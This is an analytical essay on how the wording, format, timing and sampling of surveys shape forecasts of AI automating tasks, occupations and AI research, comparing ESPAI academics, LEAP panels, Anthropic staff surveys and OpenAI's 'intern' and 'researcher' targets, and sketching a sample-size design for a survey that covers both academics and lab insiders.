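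Pooling is easier to defend as a summary than as a measurement. It prevents 2047 from being presented as the survey's only answer, but it also hides the 63-year gap, which is the best evidence of how much the wording matters. Adamczewski wants the separate results to stay available and advises against reporting a single 50% year, whichever method produced it. In his short version, the surveyed researchers put the chance of automating all tasks or occupations at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. A longer version adds how much respondents disagreed. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

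The survey team liked the reanalysis but hasn't adopted its main changes. In a December 2024 AI Impacts blog post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, survey co-author Ben Weinstein-Raun recommended the report and its open code. Adamczewski expected AI Impacts to use that code for later rounds. But the journal version of the 2023 results, published ten months after the post, still uses gamma curves and means and gives separate dates for tasks and occupations.

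### Which date people quote

To see which date other researchers repeat, Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the January 2024 preprint. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations, and the other 13 gave neither.

Seven papers are a small sample, but the pattern is unlikely to be an accident. If the six that gave a single date had each chosen it by tossing a coin, the chance of all six choosing the tasks date would be 1 in 64. The other date was easy to find, since the abstract of Grace and colleagues' preprint includes both. This doesn't show that anyone picked the earlier date to make a point, since the tasks date comes first in the abstract and rests on more answers, and "high-level machine intelligence" sounds closer to what many papers on advanced AI are about.

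News reports have also favoured the 2047 date. PYMNTS's October 2025 headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, omits both the 50% chance attached to that date and the later date for occupations. The article gives the later date, 2116, but attributes the gap to "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation". That explanation is wrong because both questions asked about feasibility, and the article doesn't mention that the gap might come from the wording. It also describes the survey as released "this month" without mentioning that respondents had answered it two years earlier.

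COINTURK FINANCE, a financial news site, used the heading "What If AI Outperforms Humans by 2047?" The text gives the 50% chance, but the heading alone gives readers the year without the probability or the survey question that produced it.

After giving the 2047 date, Computerworld defined full automation of labor as the point when machines can fully automate "an occupation". The survey's definition requires that machines can automate all occupations. Taken literally, Computerworld's definition would be met once machines could automate a single job, such as truck driver, which the surveyed researchers expected to be automatable within about 12 years.

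### Should surveys ask researchers for dates at all?

Some critics object to the kind of question the survey asks, which better averaging can't fix. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that ESPAI's framing undermines the value of its findings. They say the survey treats researchers as experts with privileged access to the future, asks them for probabilities and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In their view, this approach reveals very little about how uncertain researchers are or how much they differ. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

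The complaint about uncertainty and diversity applies more to the headline dates than to the survey. The three answers per milestone record some of each respondent's uncertainty, and the published data show how widely respondents disagree. The complaint about other ways of thinking is harder to dismiss, because a respondent who considers "every task" too vague to forecast can only skip the question or enter numbers anyway.

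O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own survey in the summer of 2024 and analysed answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online. They reported a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts cites 4%, which matches the rate based only on the answers they analysed.

In one survey, people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and only about 3% named existential risk. In ESPAI, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Both results could be accurate, because someone can give a catastrophe a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation.

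Wording also affects surveys that avoid forecasts. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, but they deliberately didn't define it or set a deadline. A person who expects it in 2030 and another who expects something much less capable in 2300 could both agree. The researchers acknowledge that respondents will have understood the terms differently.

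Five months before that paper came out, ESPAI's team had defended asking for forecasts. In its October 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts argues that nobody can avoid guessing about the future, because a government that decides whether to regulate a technology or speed it up is already betting on what the technology will do. Without a trustworthy quantitative model, it says, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. It adds that even unreliable forecasts can correct a false belief, such as that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. It recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and a reason for closer study.

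This is a good argument for asking researchers, but a weaker one for relying on a particular year. Grace and colleagues also note that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging helps when guesses that are too early cancel guesses that are too late, but it doesn't remove an error that comes from the wording, because the wording pushes everyone who reads it in the same direction. The number of usable answers to the two questions almost quadrupled between 2022 and 2023, but the published dates for tasks and occupations were still 69 years apart.

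## What wordings are put to people inside the leading AI companies?

Staff at the leading AI companies have mostly answered different questions from ESPAI's. Interviewers have asked lab insiders how AI might speed up research, and Anthropic has asked its staff whether a particular model could replace a junior colleague. OpenAI has set public targets for systems it calls an "intern" and a "researcher".

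| Who answered or set the target | When | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI's surveyed researchers | October 2023 | Unaided machines do the job of AI researcher better and more cheaply than people |
| 25 researchers, seven of them lab insiders, interviewed by Field and colleagues | August and September 2025 | AI systems "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models |
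| 18 Anthropic staff | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 can completely automate a junior machine learning researcher |
| 16 Anthropic staff | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it |
| 18 Anthropic staff | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview can replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, now or after three months of such improvements |
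| OpenAI, as a target for September 2026 | October 2025 | An "intern" carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction |
| OpenAI, as a target for March 2028 | October 2025 | An "automated AI researcher" advances the field under human supervision |

Analysts fit curves to ESPAI answers to estimate a year, but they can't do this with the answers from Anthropic's staff, who looked no more than three months ahead.

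### Interviews about AI that contributes to research

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at a frontier company, which the study defines as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and four used to work at one. Nine were academics: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students. The other five were two scientists at other big technology companies, a startup founder and two people at nonprofits.

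The team found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on related topics. The other ten came through professional contacts or recommendations from earlier participants. People recruited this way have probably thought more about AI that does AI research than the typical ESPAI respondent. The team also looked for critics of the idea and asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them.

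The interviews were about ASARA (AI systems for AI R&D automation). Participants heard that such systems can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Field and colleagues took the term from an essay by Eth for the research group Forethought, where it means AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They loosened the definition so that participants could describe the future they expected without being led towards a particular one.

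The two definitions differ greatly. A coding assistant that saves every researcher an hour a day arguably makes a meaningful contribution without replacing anyone. Participants also named very different milestones for the arrival of ASARA. A professor suggested a model that could write 10,000 lines of code, all correct. Someone at a nonprofit suggested a tenfold boost to researchers' productivity, and others named the point when "researchers are not needed anymore". Two people who agree that ASARA is close may therefore expect different things.

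None of the 14 core questions asks for a year or a probability. One of them, "How do you expect AI to accelerate AI R&D in the coming years?", presupposes the acceleration. Before the question about milestones, participants who hadn't read *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, heard a summary in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence during 2027. That date could have anchored their answers.

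Seventeen participants described roughly the same route, in which AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of research while people chose the direction, and finally run whole research cycles alone. Most of the lab insiders thought this route was clear and that steady improvement would be enough. The academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Former lab staff were divided, while participants from nonprofits and other companies mostly expected major obstacles.

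Some of this disagreement may come from what each person imagined AI would have to do. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, which he pictured as a huge search through the settings that affect a model's performance. A more doubtful doctoral student was thinking of ideas that change the direction of a whole field. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

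The study is too small to measure how opinion divides inside the companies. If one of the seven lab insiders had taken a different view, that group's split would have changed by 14 percentage points. The sample also wasn't random. The first author alone identified the themes in the transcripts, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have agreed. For the charts that compare groups, the team had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classify each participant's position from the transcript. Field and colleagues say they make no definitive claims about a consensus and mainly wanted to learn why people expected what they did.

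Two smaller studies used interviews. Owen interviewed eight researchers about the tasks that make up AI research and when AI would be able to do them. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson gave five researchers a hypothetical scenario in which AI had fully automated AI research, and discussed with them where AI labour would speed up progress and what would hold it back. Someone can answer the second study's questions in detail while thinking the scenario is a century away or will never happen.

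### Could this model replace a junior colleague?

Anthropic has asked its staff about models they can already use. It publishes the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its abilities and risks. The surveys helped the company decide whether a model had crossed its safety policy's threshold for the automation of AI research.

To assess Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from among the 30 heaviest internal users of its programming tool, Claude Code. They each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. Anthropic then asked them whether it could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher. Two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats, but none thought it had crossed that threshold.

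Anthropic had decided in advance to rule the threshold out if fewer than half of the participants said yes and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below three times. The median was an improvement of 100%, or twice the output. The mean was 220%, or 3.2 times the output, so the model would have exceeded the limit if Anthropic had used the mean.

The next survey, on Claude Opus 4.6, shows how much a follow-up conversation can change people's answers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' abilities, saw the questionnaire and described it in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether the model could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of the 16 participants at first chose an answer other than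 "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never answered the question directly. It suggested that it would be more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

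Clearing up misunderstandings is reasonable, but Anthropic did so only with people whose answers implied a more capable model, so the corrections could only lower the count. A participant who answered "unlikely" because she was picturing a senior scientist would not have been prompted to correct her answer. METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a questionnaire. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure in this case.

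The questionnaire may also have nudged people in the same direction. Its title named the safety level at stake, and its opening line said that staff's answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The lowest possible answer, "unlikely", was so broad that all 16 people would have ticked it even if they had each thought there was a 45% chance. METR recommended more neutral wording and a lower option, such as a chance below 1%, or a box for any percentage. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

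In April 2026, Anthropic reported what 18 of its staff thought of a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic didn't hold clarifying conversations this time, and said it suspected the numbers would have gone down if it had.

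Initial answers hardly changed between the two surveys, from five of 16 people to five of 18. The published results rose from none to five, but the lack of a follow-up the second time is enough to explain that. The groups are too small to show whether opinion inside the company moved.

Anthropic's technical staff also estimated how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than having no AI at all. Their average, a geometric mean, was about four times. Anthropic estimated that this made its overall progress less than twice as fast, partly because promising ideas still need computing power for large tests. It calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity boost about ten times larger, or roughly 40 times. If progress grows as a fixed power e of productivity, the effect of the actual boost follows:

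40^e = 2, so e ≈ 0.19, and 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

On that assumption, progress was about 30% faster. The same employee could therefore correctly report that the model had quadrupled her output, that it had made the company's progress about 30% faster, and that it couldn't replace the newest member of her team.

By July 2026 the threshold was worded differently. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, likely because of automated research. The section on AI research reports no staff survey. Anthropic relied most on its own daily use of the model, and the model did not seem close to replacing these employees, "especially relatively senior ones".

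Replacing a whole research staff is much harder than replacing its most junior member, so Anthropic's statements about the two models use different standards. Anthropic's cost condition is easier to meet than ESPAI's, because a system that did the work at three times the staff's cost would satisfy it, while ESPAI requires the machine to be cheaper.

In its *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic also asked staff what percentage of their work "involved" AI tools twelve months earlier. An engineer who wrote all her own code but consulted Claude about every piece of it could answer 80–100%.

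### An intern and a researcher

OpenAI has expressed its expectations as job titles. On a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to build a research assistant as capable as an intern by September 2026, followed by a fully automated "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*).

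On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target, a "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Many human interns couldn't do tasks of that length. But a good intern can also take a vague request, find out what the team needs and come back with something useful, which OpenAI's definition doesn't require.

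OpenAI's data on how its researchers use AI agents fit the definition. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. When OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of research work, high-level planning made up a minimal share. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

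The most quoted figure from the announcement is that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If a workday is eight hours, that is about 25 hours of agent work per person per day, or about three agents running throughout each researcher's workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a bug might save a person anywhere from ten minutes to a week of work.

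News coverage largely adopted OpenAI's own standard. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had achieved the goal "according to its own metrics", and Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* repeated the definition from the announcement. eWeek went further and described the intern as a "parallel execution layer around human researchers", in which people decide what to do and agents work on limited pieces of it.

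The target for March 2028 is less clear. OpenAI now describes an automated AI researcher that "can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and make AI systems safer. Bellan's earlier report called it fully automated. A supervised system might do nearly all the work of a research team and still fall short of ESPAI's definition, which excludes machines that need human help. The 2026 announcement doesn't specify how long a task the system must be able to finish or what share of a researcher's job it must do. Without such criteria, OpenAI and its critics could disagree in 2028 about whether the same system meets the target.

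The wordings also explain how OpenAI could announce an automated intern less than seven weeks after Anthropic had described its own new model as not close to replacing its researchers. A model could pass OpenAI's test without passing Anthropic's, because OpenAI's intern needs a person to define each task. In the survey on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff had listed managing vague, week-long tasks among the model's main weaknesses compared with an entry-level employee.

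### One label, two meanings

Researchers use the phrase "self-improvement" just as loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviewed 1,250 papers and found that the field's vocabulary covers "fundamentally different ambitions". Researchers apply the term both to a chatbot that corrects a mistake in its own draft and to an agent that rewrites its own code. The paper proposes asking what the system improves and whether a person checks the result. In nearly all the reviewed papers, the system improves against a fixed outside standard, and people still audit the outcome.

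Chen and colleagues take their stages of automation from an essay by Anthropic. The stages begin with people writing all the code and end with "closing the loop", when AI agents design and train their own successors. According to the essay, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, but people still had to choose which problems mattered. An insider who says AI research is "80% automated" might therefore mean only that AI writes 80% of the code.

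"High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), ESPAI's term for machines that can do all tasks, also has a second meaning. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, works with the website AI Digest on a yearly forecasting survey. When the 2026 edition opened, Eli Lifland reported in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the median participant in the 2025 edition expected HLMI by 2030. He defined it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. An AI that couldn't do physical work such as rewiring a house could meet this definition, however much it cost to run, but ESPAI's definition has both physical and cost requirements.

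However, another account of the 2025 survey gives a different definition. The research group Epoch AI, writing with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, quotes ESPAI's wording about doing every task "better and more cheaply than human workers" and adds that this seemingly includes robotics. Both accounts give a median of 2030, but they can't both be right about what the participants were forecasting.

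ESPAI's closest equivalent to the 2030 date is 2043, the median year for a 50% chance among respondents who supplied years in 2023. If the forecasters saw ESPAI's definition, the wording of the milestone can't explain the 13-year gap. If they saw the narrower one, some of the gap could come from leaving out physical work and cost.

These forecasters weren't lab insiders as a group, though the survey's link to *AI 2027* may lead people to think they were. The organisers recruited most of the 421 participants through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Of these, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of that group had five years or less. Participants were also unusually worried about AI. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

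Designing experiments, writing code and interpreting results are cognitive tasks, so the cognitive definition of HLMI covers AI research. Leaving cost aside, a forecaster who gives HLMI under this definition a 50% chance by 2030 should give the automation of AI research at least a 50% chance by then.

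## Can surveyed academics be compared with people inside the leading AI companies?

Surveyed academics and lab insiders can be compared fairly only if they answered the same question, in the same format, at about the same time. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the automation of AI research. When an employee of a leading company says "five years" and a headline puts academic opinion at 2116, the gap could reflect differences in the wording of the milestone, the answer format, the date of asking and who responded, as well as a real difference in belief. ESPAI's results give rough estimates of how much wording, format and date matter.

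### A worked example

Suppose a lab insider said in October 2023 that machines would probably be able to do all human work within five years. ESPAI's forecast from the same month was 93 years for all occupations, 18.6 times as long. The steps in the table lead from the academics' figure to the insider's, with one change at each step.

| Who answered, and how | Years to a 50% chance | Factor removed by this step |
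|---|---|---|
| Surveyed researchers, all occupations, both formats | 93 | |
| Surveyed researchers, all tasks, both formats | 24 | 3.9 |
| Surveyed researchers, all tasks, supplying years | 17 | 1.4 |
| Invented insider | 5 | 3.4 |

Only the last factor, 3.4, could reflect a difference between academics and insiders. The first two steps don't reflect a difference in belief, because random groups of the same researchers gave all three of the longer waits.

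Ratios are a better way to compare these waits than differences in years. Two waits under 20 years can't be more than 20 years apart, however strongly people disagree, so subtraction can make a large disagreement look minor. Of the 88-year gap, the wording accounts for 69 years and the format for seven, which leaves only 12. Ratios also suit the answers better because respondents differ from each other by multiples. In 2023, the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile for all tasks were 7, 20 and 50 years, each between two and three times the one before.

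The leftover factor depends on how the insider arrived at her five years and on which summary of the academics' answers one uses. If she had answered in probabilities and put the chance within five years at 50%, the academics' matching figure would be 34 years, and the leftover factor would be 6.8. Among academics who answered in years, the medians were 70 years for all occupations and 20 for all tasks, so the wording accounts for a factor of 3.5 and the leftover factor is 4.

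None of these questions is about AI research alone. The example uses them because their dates are available for both wordings, and for all tasks in both formats. An insider who says "five years" may well mean AI research, which would change the comparison again. ESPAI's forecast was 19 years for a machine that can study a given question and write the paper, 3.8 times the insider's figure. For the whole job of AI researcher, it was more than 27 years, at least 5.4 times the insider's figure. If the insider meant a system that does most of the work while a few people direct it, ESPAI has no matching question.

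### When each group answered

Most of lab insiders' reports on automating research date from 2025 and 2026, while the newest ESPAI results are from October 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the all-tasks forecast moved 13 years earlier. This shortened the predicted wait by a factor of 1.5, slightly more than the effect of the answer format. Because forecasts can shift this much between surveys, answers from 2023 can't represent academic opinion in 2026.

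Nobody can correct them by extending the trend either, because it hasn't been steady. The same forecast had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

The passage of time alone changes the worked example. If the insider instead says "five years" in October 2026, they mean 2031. The academics' 17 years, counted from 2023, end in 2040, 14 years after the insider's forecast. The leftover factor therefore drops from 3.4 to 2.8 even if no academic has changed their mind. If the academics had also shortened their expected wait by a factor of 1.5, it would be about nine years and the leftover factor would be 1.8. That reduction is only a guess, but one of the same size has happened before.

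Forecasters who publish repeated estimates have changed them substantially since 2023. Grace and colleagues note that the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) describe a faster change at the AI Futures Project. Their milestone is when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In three months, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Comparing Kokotajlo's December estimate with a colleague's from April would therefore have shown a large disagreement that was mostly due to the difference in dates.

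These groups are small or self-selected, and broader panels have moved less. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question about AI's impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again in April or May 2026. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10, the maximum. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. About three-quarters of participants, including members of the public, stayed within one point of their first answer. The same people answered both times, so the rise wasn't caused by a change in who took part.

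### Who responded, and where they work

People in industry, who are closest to the technology, were 61% as common among ESPAI's respondents as among its non-respondents. Their underrepresentation might have made the forecast dates later, but a hypothetical example shows that it can hardly have moved them much.

Suppose 30% of non-respondents worked in industry. Then about 18% of respondents did, and about 28% of everyone the team contacted. Suppose also that industry authors put the chance of automating all tasks by 2047 at 70%, while everyone else put it at 46%. The respondents' average would be about 50%. Weighting industry authors by their share of everyone contacted would raise it only to about 53%, even with this large difference of opinion.

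It is less clear whether industry authors expect earlier dates. Grace and colleagues found no statistically significant association between most background factors and respondents' beliefs about high-level machine intelligence. The exception for timing was the region where respondents had studied. Citation count and time in the field made no significant difference, but those comparisons used groups of 36 to 65 people, so they could easily have missed a difference of a third in the expected wait.

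The journal article on the 2023 survey prints no dates for industry and academia separately. It does compare their views on what the technology would do to humanity, and they are close:

| Median probability of each outcome | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

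On the questions about human extinction, the median was 5% in both groups. Answers differed more by how much people had thought about the matter, with a median of 9% among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5% among those who had thought about it little. Lab insiders have probably thought about AI's future more than the average conference author has, so a comparison that ignores this could attribute to their employer a difference caused by that thinking, or by the worry that prompted it.

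Similar views about outcomes don't guarantee similar views about dates. The ESPAI team has made the anonymised answers public, and if the file records where respondents work, anyone could quickly compare the dates. That would be worth doing, but it would compare academia with industry as a whole. A respondent who improves a shop's product recommendations counts as industry, and ESPAI's published results don't show how many respondents worked at the companies that build the most capable models, though there were probably few.

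Researchers may also misjudge how much they disagree with each other. In 2023, ESPAI asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said a moderate amount and 44% "not much". But among those who supplied years for all tasks, the predicted wait at the 85th percentile was seven times as long as at the 15th.

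### Groups that answered the same questions

LEAP comes closest to a fair comparison, because its academics and company staff answer identical questions in the same weeks. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported the first three waves in November 2025, the panel included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Forty-one of the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

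The institute compared every pair of expert groups on each question where one answer clearly meant more AI progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 if the groups held identical views, so this is at most slight evidence of real differences. The institute concluded that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts largely predict similar futures, though individuals within each group disagree widely.

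This is good evidence against a large gap between academia and industry in general, but weaker evidence about lab insiders. Four groups make six pairs, so only 68 of the comparisons were between computer scientists and industry. Staff of the five leading companies also made up just a quarter or so of the industry group. If those 20 people expected a milestone in half the time everyone else did, the typical wait in the industry group would be only 17% shorter. With 76 people on each side and answers as spread out as ESPAI's, a test would usually miss a difference that small.

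The same report contrasts the panel's views with those of the heads of AI companies, which the institute described as sharply different. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Elon Musk of xAI wrote that AI might exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. The panel, on average, gave a 23% chance to the scenario of rapid progress by 2030.

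The two groups probably do differ, but the comparison doesn't show by how much. "Almost all things" leaves room for exceptions, and the statement doesn't mention cost. The leaders chose their own milestones and spoke in public, on behalf of companies that raise money from investors. The panellists filled in a questionnaire, and their 23% is a predicted share of a vote. We can't tell from this how the leaders would have answered the panel's question, or whether their own staff agree with them.

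LEAP's 2026 forecasts don't provide this comparison. In its summary of the April and May wave, the institute reports separate results for experts, superforecasters and the public, but it groups computer scientists and company staff together as experts.

| Median forecast, April–May 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AGI arrives, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | — |
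| Year AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Length of task AI can do with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

For the AGI question, experts forecast when more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. The system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much as the human. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it happens at all, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.

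Comparing this with ESPAI requires converting the conditional forecast to an unconditional one. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% in the conditional forecast, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the points for 2050 and 2065, or around 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats several medians as one person's forecast. It is ten years later than ESPAI's 2047 for all tasks, even though the panel answered two and a half years later, included staff of leading companies, and considered a milestone that leaves out physical work and allows a much higher cost. The requirements of commercial availability and majority agreement may explain some of the difference. Still, including insiders in the sample doesn't guarantee an early date.

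The panel has also devoted a wave to AI research and development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports answers from November and December 2025. The questions were about measurable outcomes, such as scores on hard programming problems and the share of junior staff among new hires at technology companies. In one question, respondents forecast when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each reach a valuation of $10 billion. The median dates were the end of 2032 for experts, 2033 for superforecasters and 2031 for the public. The medians of these very different groups were within two years of each other on this concrete question, but such a small company could reach that value without any of its AI systems doing research.

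Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) came closer to deliberately sampling lab insiders. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they recruited industry participants from the organisations behind the most capable models and asked them the same questions as academic economists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), 69 economists and 52 industry and policy experts answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group.

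Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Economists aren't AI researchers, and the study didn't ask when research would be automated, but this result is relevant to interpreting a gap between academics and insiders. If some ESPAI respondents were thinking of adoption when they predicted when all occupations would be automated, an insider talking about capabilities could share their doubts about AI's economic effects and still predict five years.

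### A survey of both groups

In the missing survey, an outside organisation would invite AI academics and lab insiders in the same month and promise both groups that their employers wouldn't see individual answers. A random half of each group would get the all-tasks question, and the other half would get the all-occupations question. Everyone would answer in the same format, and either both questions or neither would include the assumption that science continues undisturbed.

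The design would measure the difference between academics and insiders who saw the same wording, and test whether the wording has the same effect on both groups. Among ESPAI respondents who supplied years, asking about occupations made the median wait 3.5 times as long. If insiders have a more settled view of the subject, the effect might be much smaller for them.

The spread of the 2023 answers shows how many people this would take. It makes sense to work with logarithms, because a twofold difference is then the same size whether the waits are 5 and 10 years or 50 and 100. In a normal distribution, the 15th and 85th percentiles are 2.07 standard deviations apart. The answers that Adamczewski tabulates for a 50% chance therefore give these standard deviations:

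- All tasks (7 to 50 years): (ln 50 − ln 7) / 2.07 = 0.95
- All occupations (20 to 200 years): (ln 200 − ln 20) / 2.07 = 1.11

To have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's waits are R times as long as the other's, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each cell needs n people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln R)²

For a twofold difference, R is 2 and (ln R)² is 0.48, so n is about 30 with the standard deviation for tasks and about 40 with the larger standard deviation for occupations.

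Testing whether the wording affects the groups differently takes more people, because the estimate combines the random error of four cells instead of two:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ²(tasks) + σ²(occupations)) / (ln R)²

If the answers to both questions were spread as narrowly as those about tasks, this would give about 60 people per cell. With the actual spreads, it gives about 70, or 280 in all. A twofold difference here means, for example, that asking about occupations instead of tasks multiplies the academics' predicted wait by 3.5 but the insiders' by only 1.75.

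Insiders are scarcer than academics, but a large academic sample would reduce the number of insiders the survey needs by about half, because it would add almost no random error. ESPAI's 2023 sample was large enough, with 875 usable answers from people who supplied years for all tasks. About 15 to 20 insiders per wording would be enough to detect a twofold difference from the academics. Detecting a twofold difference in the effect of the wording would take about 35 per wording, or 70 across the two wordings. More than a thousand insiders signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, so getting 70 to answer a short questionnaire seems feasible.

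Detecting a large difference would take even fewer people. If the factor of 3.4 in the worked example were real, about ten people in each group would usually be enough to detect it. In 2025, LEAP already had enough people (20 employees of leading companies and 76 computer scientists) to detect a roughly twofold difference on the all-tasks question, provided that everyone got the same wording.

These numbers assume that the logarithms of the answers are roughly normally distributed, which fits the published percentiles fairly well. For tasks, the median is 2.9 times the 15th percentile, and the 85th percentile is 2.5 times the median. Answers of "never" don't fit, and even a few of them would dominate an average of the logarithms. Comparing the ranks of the answers avoids this problem but requires about 5% more people. The calculation also assumes that insiders' answers are as spread out as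 the academics'. If insiders agree with each other more, a smaller sample would be enough.

The assumption most likely to fail is that each answer is independent. People at one company talk to each other, use the same internal models and hear the same forecasts from their managers. Suppose 5% of the variation in insiders' answers came from differences between companies, and 70 insiders came equally from five companies. Comparing insiders with academics would then require about 1.65 times as many insiders as it would if their answers were independent. Company differences would affect the test of wording much less, because colleagues would be randomly split between the two questions and their shared outlook would cancel out.

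A full version should also include direct questions about AI research. A third random group could get ESPAI's AI-researcher question, and a fourth could get a question based on a standard that a company uses, such as Anthropic's condition that a model could replace all of the company's research staff at up to five times the cost. Each extra wording requires one more group of academics and one more of insiders. Asking some people for years and others for probabilities would double the number of groups, and it matters less because the effect of the format is smaller and already well measured among academics.

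Randomly assigning question wordings can separate the effect of wording from differences between the two groups, but nobody can randomly assign researchers to employers. If insiders still predicted earlier automation than academics when given the same wording, the reason might be that they had used models their companies hadn't released. It might also be that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join those companies, or that working there makes people uncomfortable admitting that they expect slow progress. Surveying the same people before and after they change jobs would help to distinguish these explanations. So would surveying former employees, whose inside knowledge is somewhat out of date but who have less to gain from optimism.

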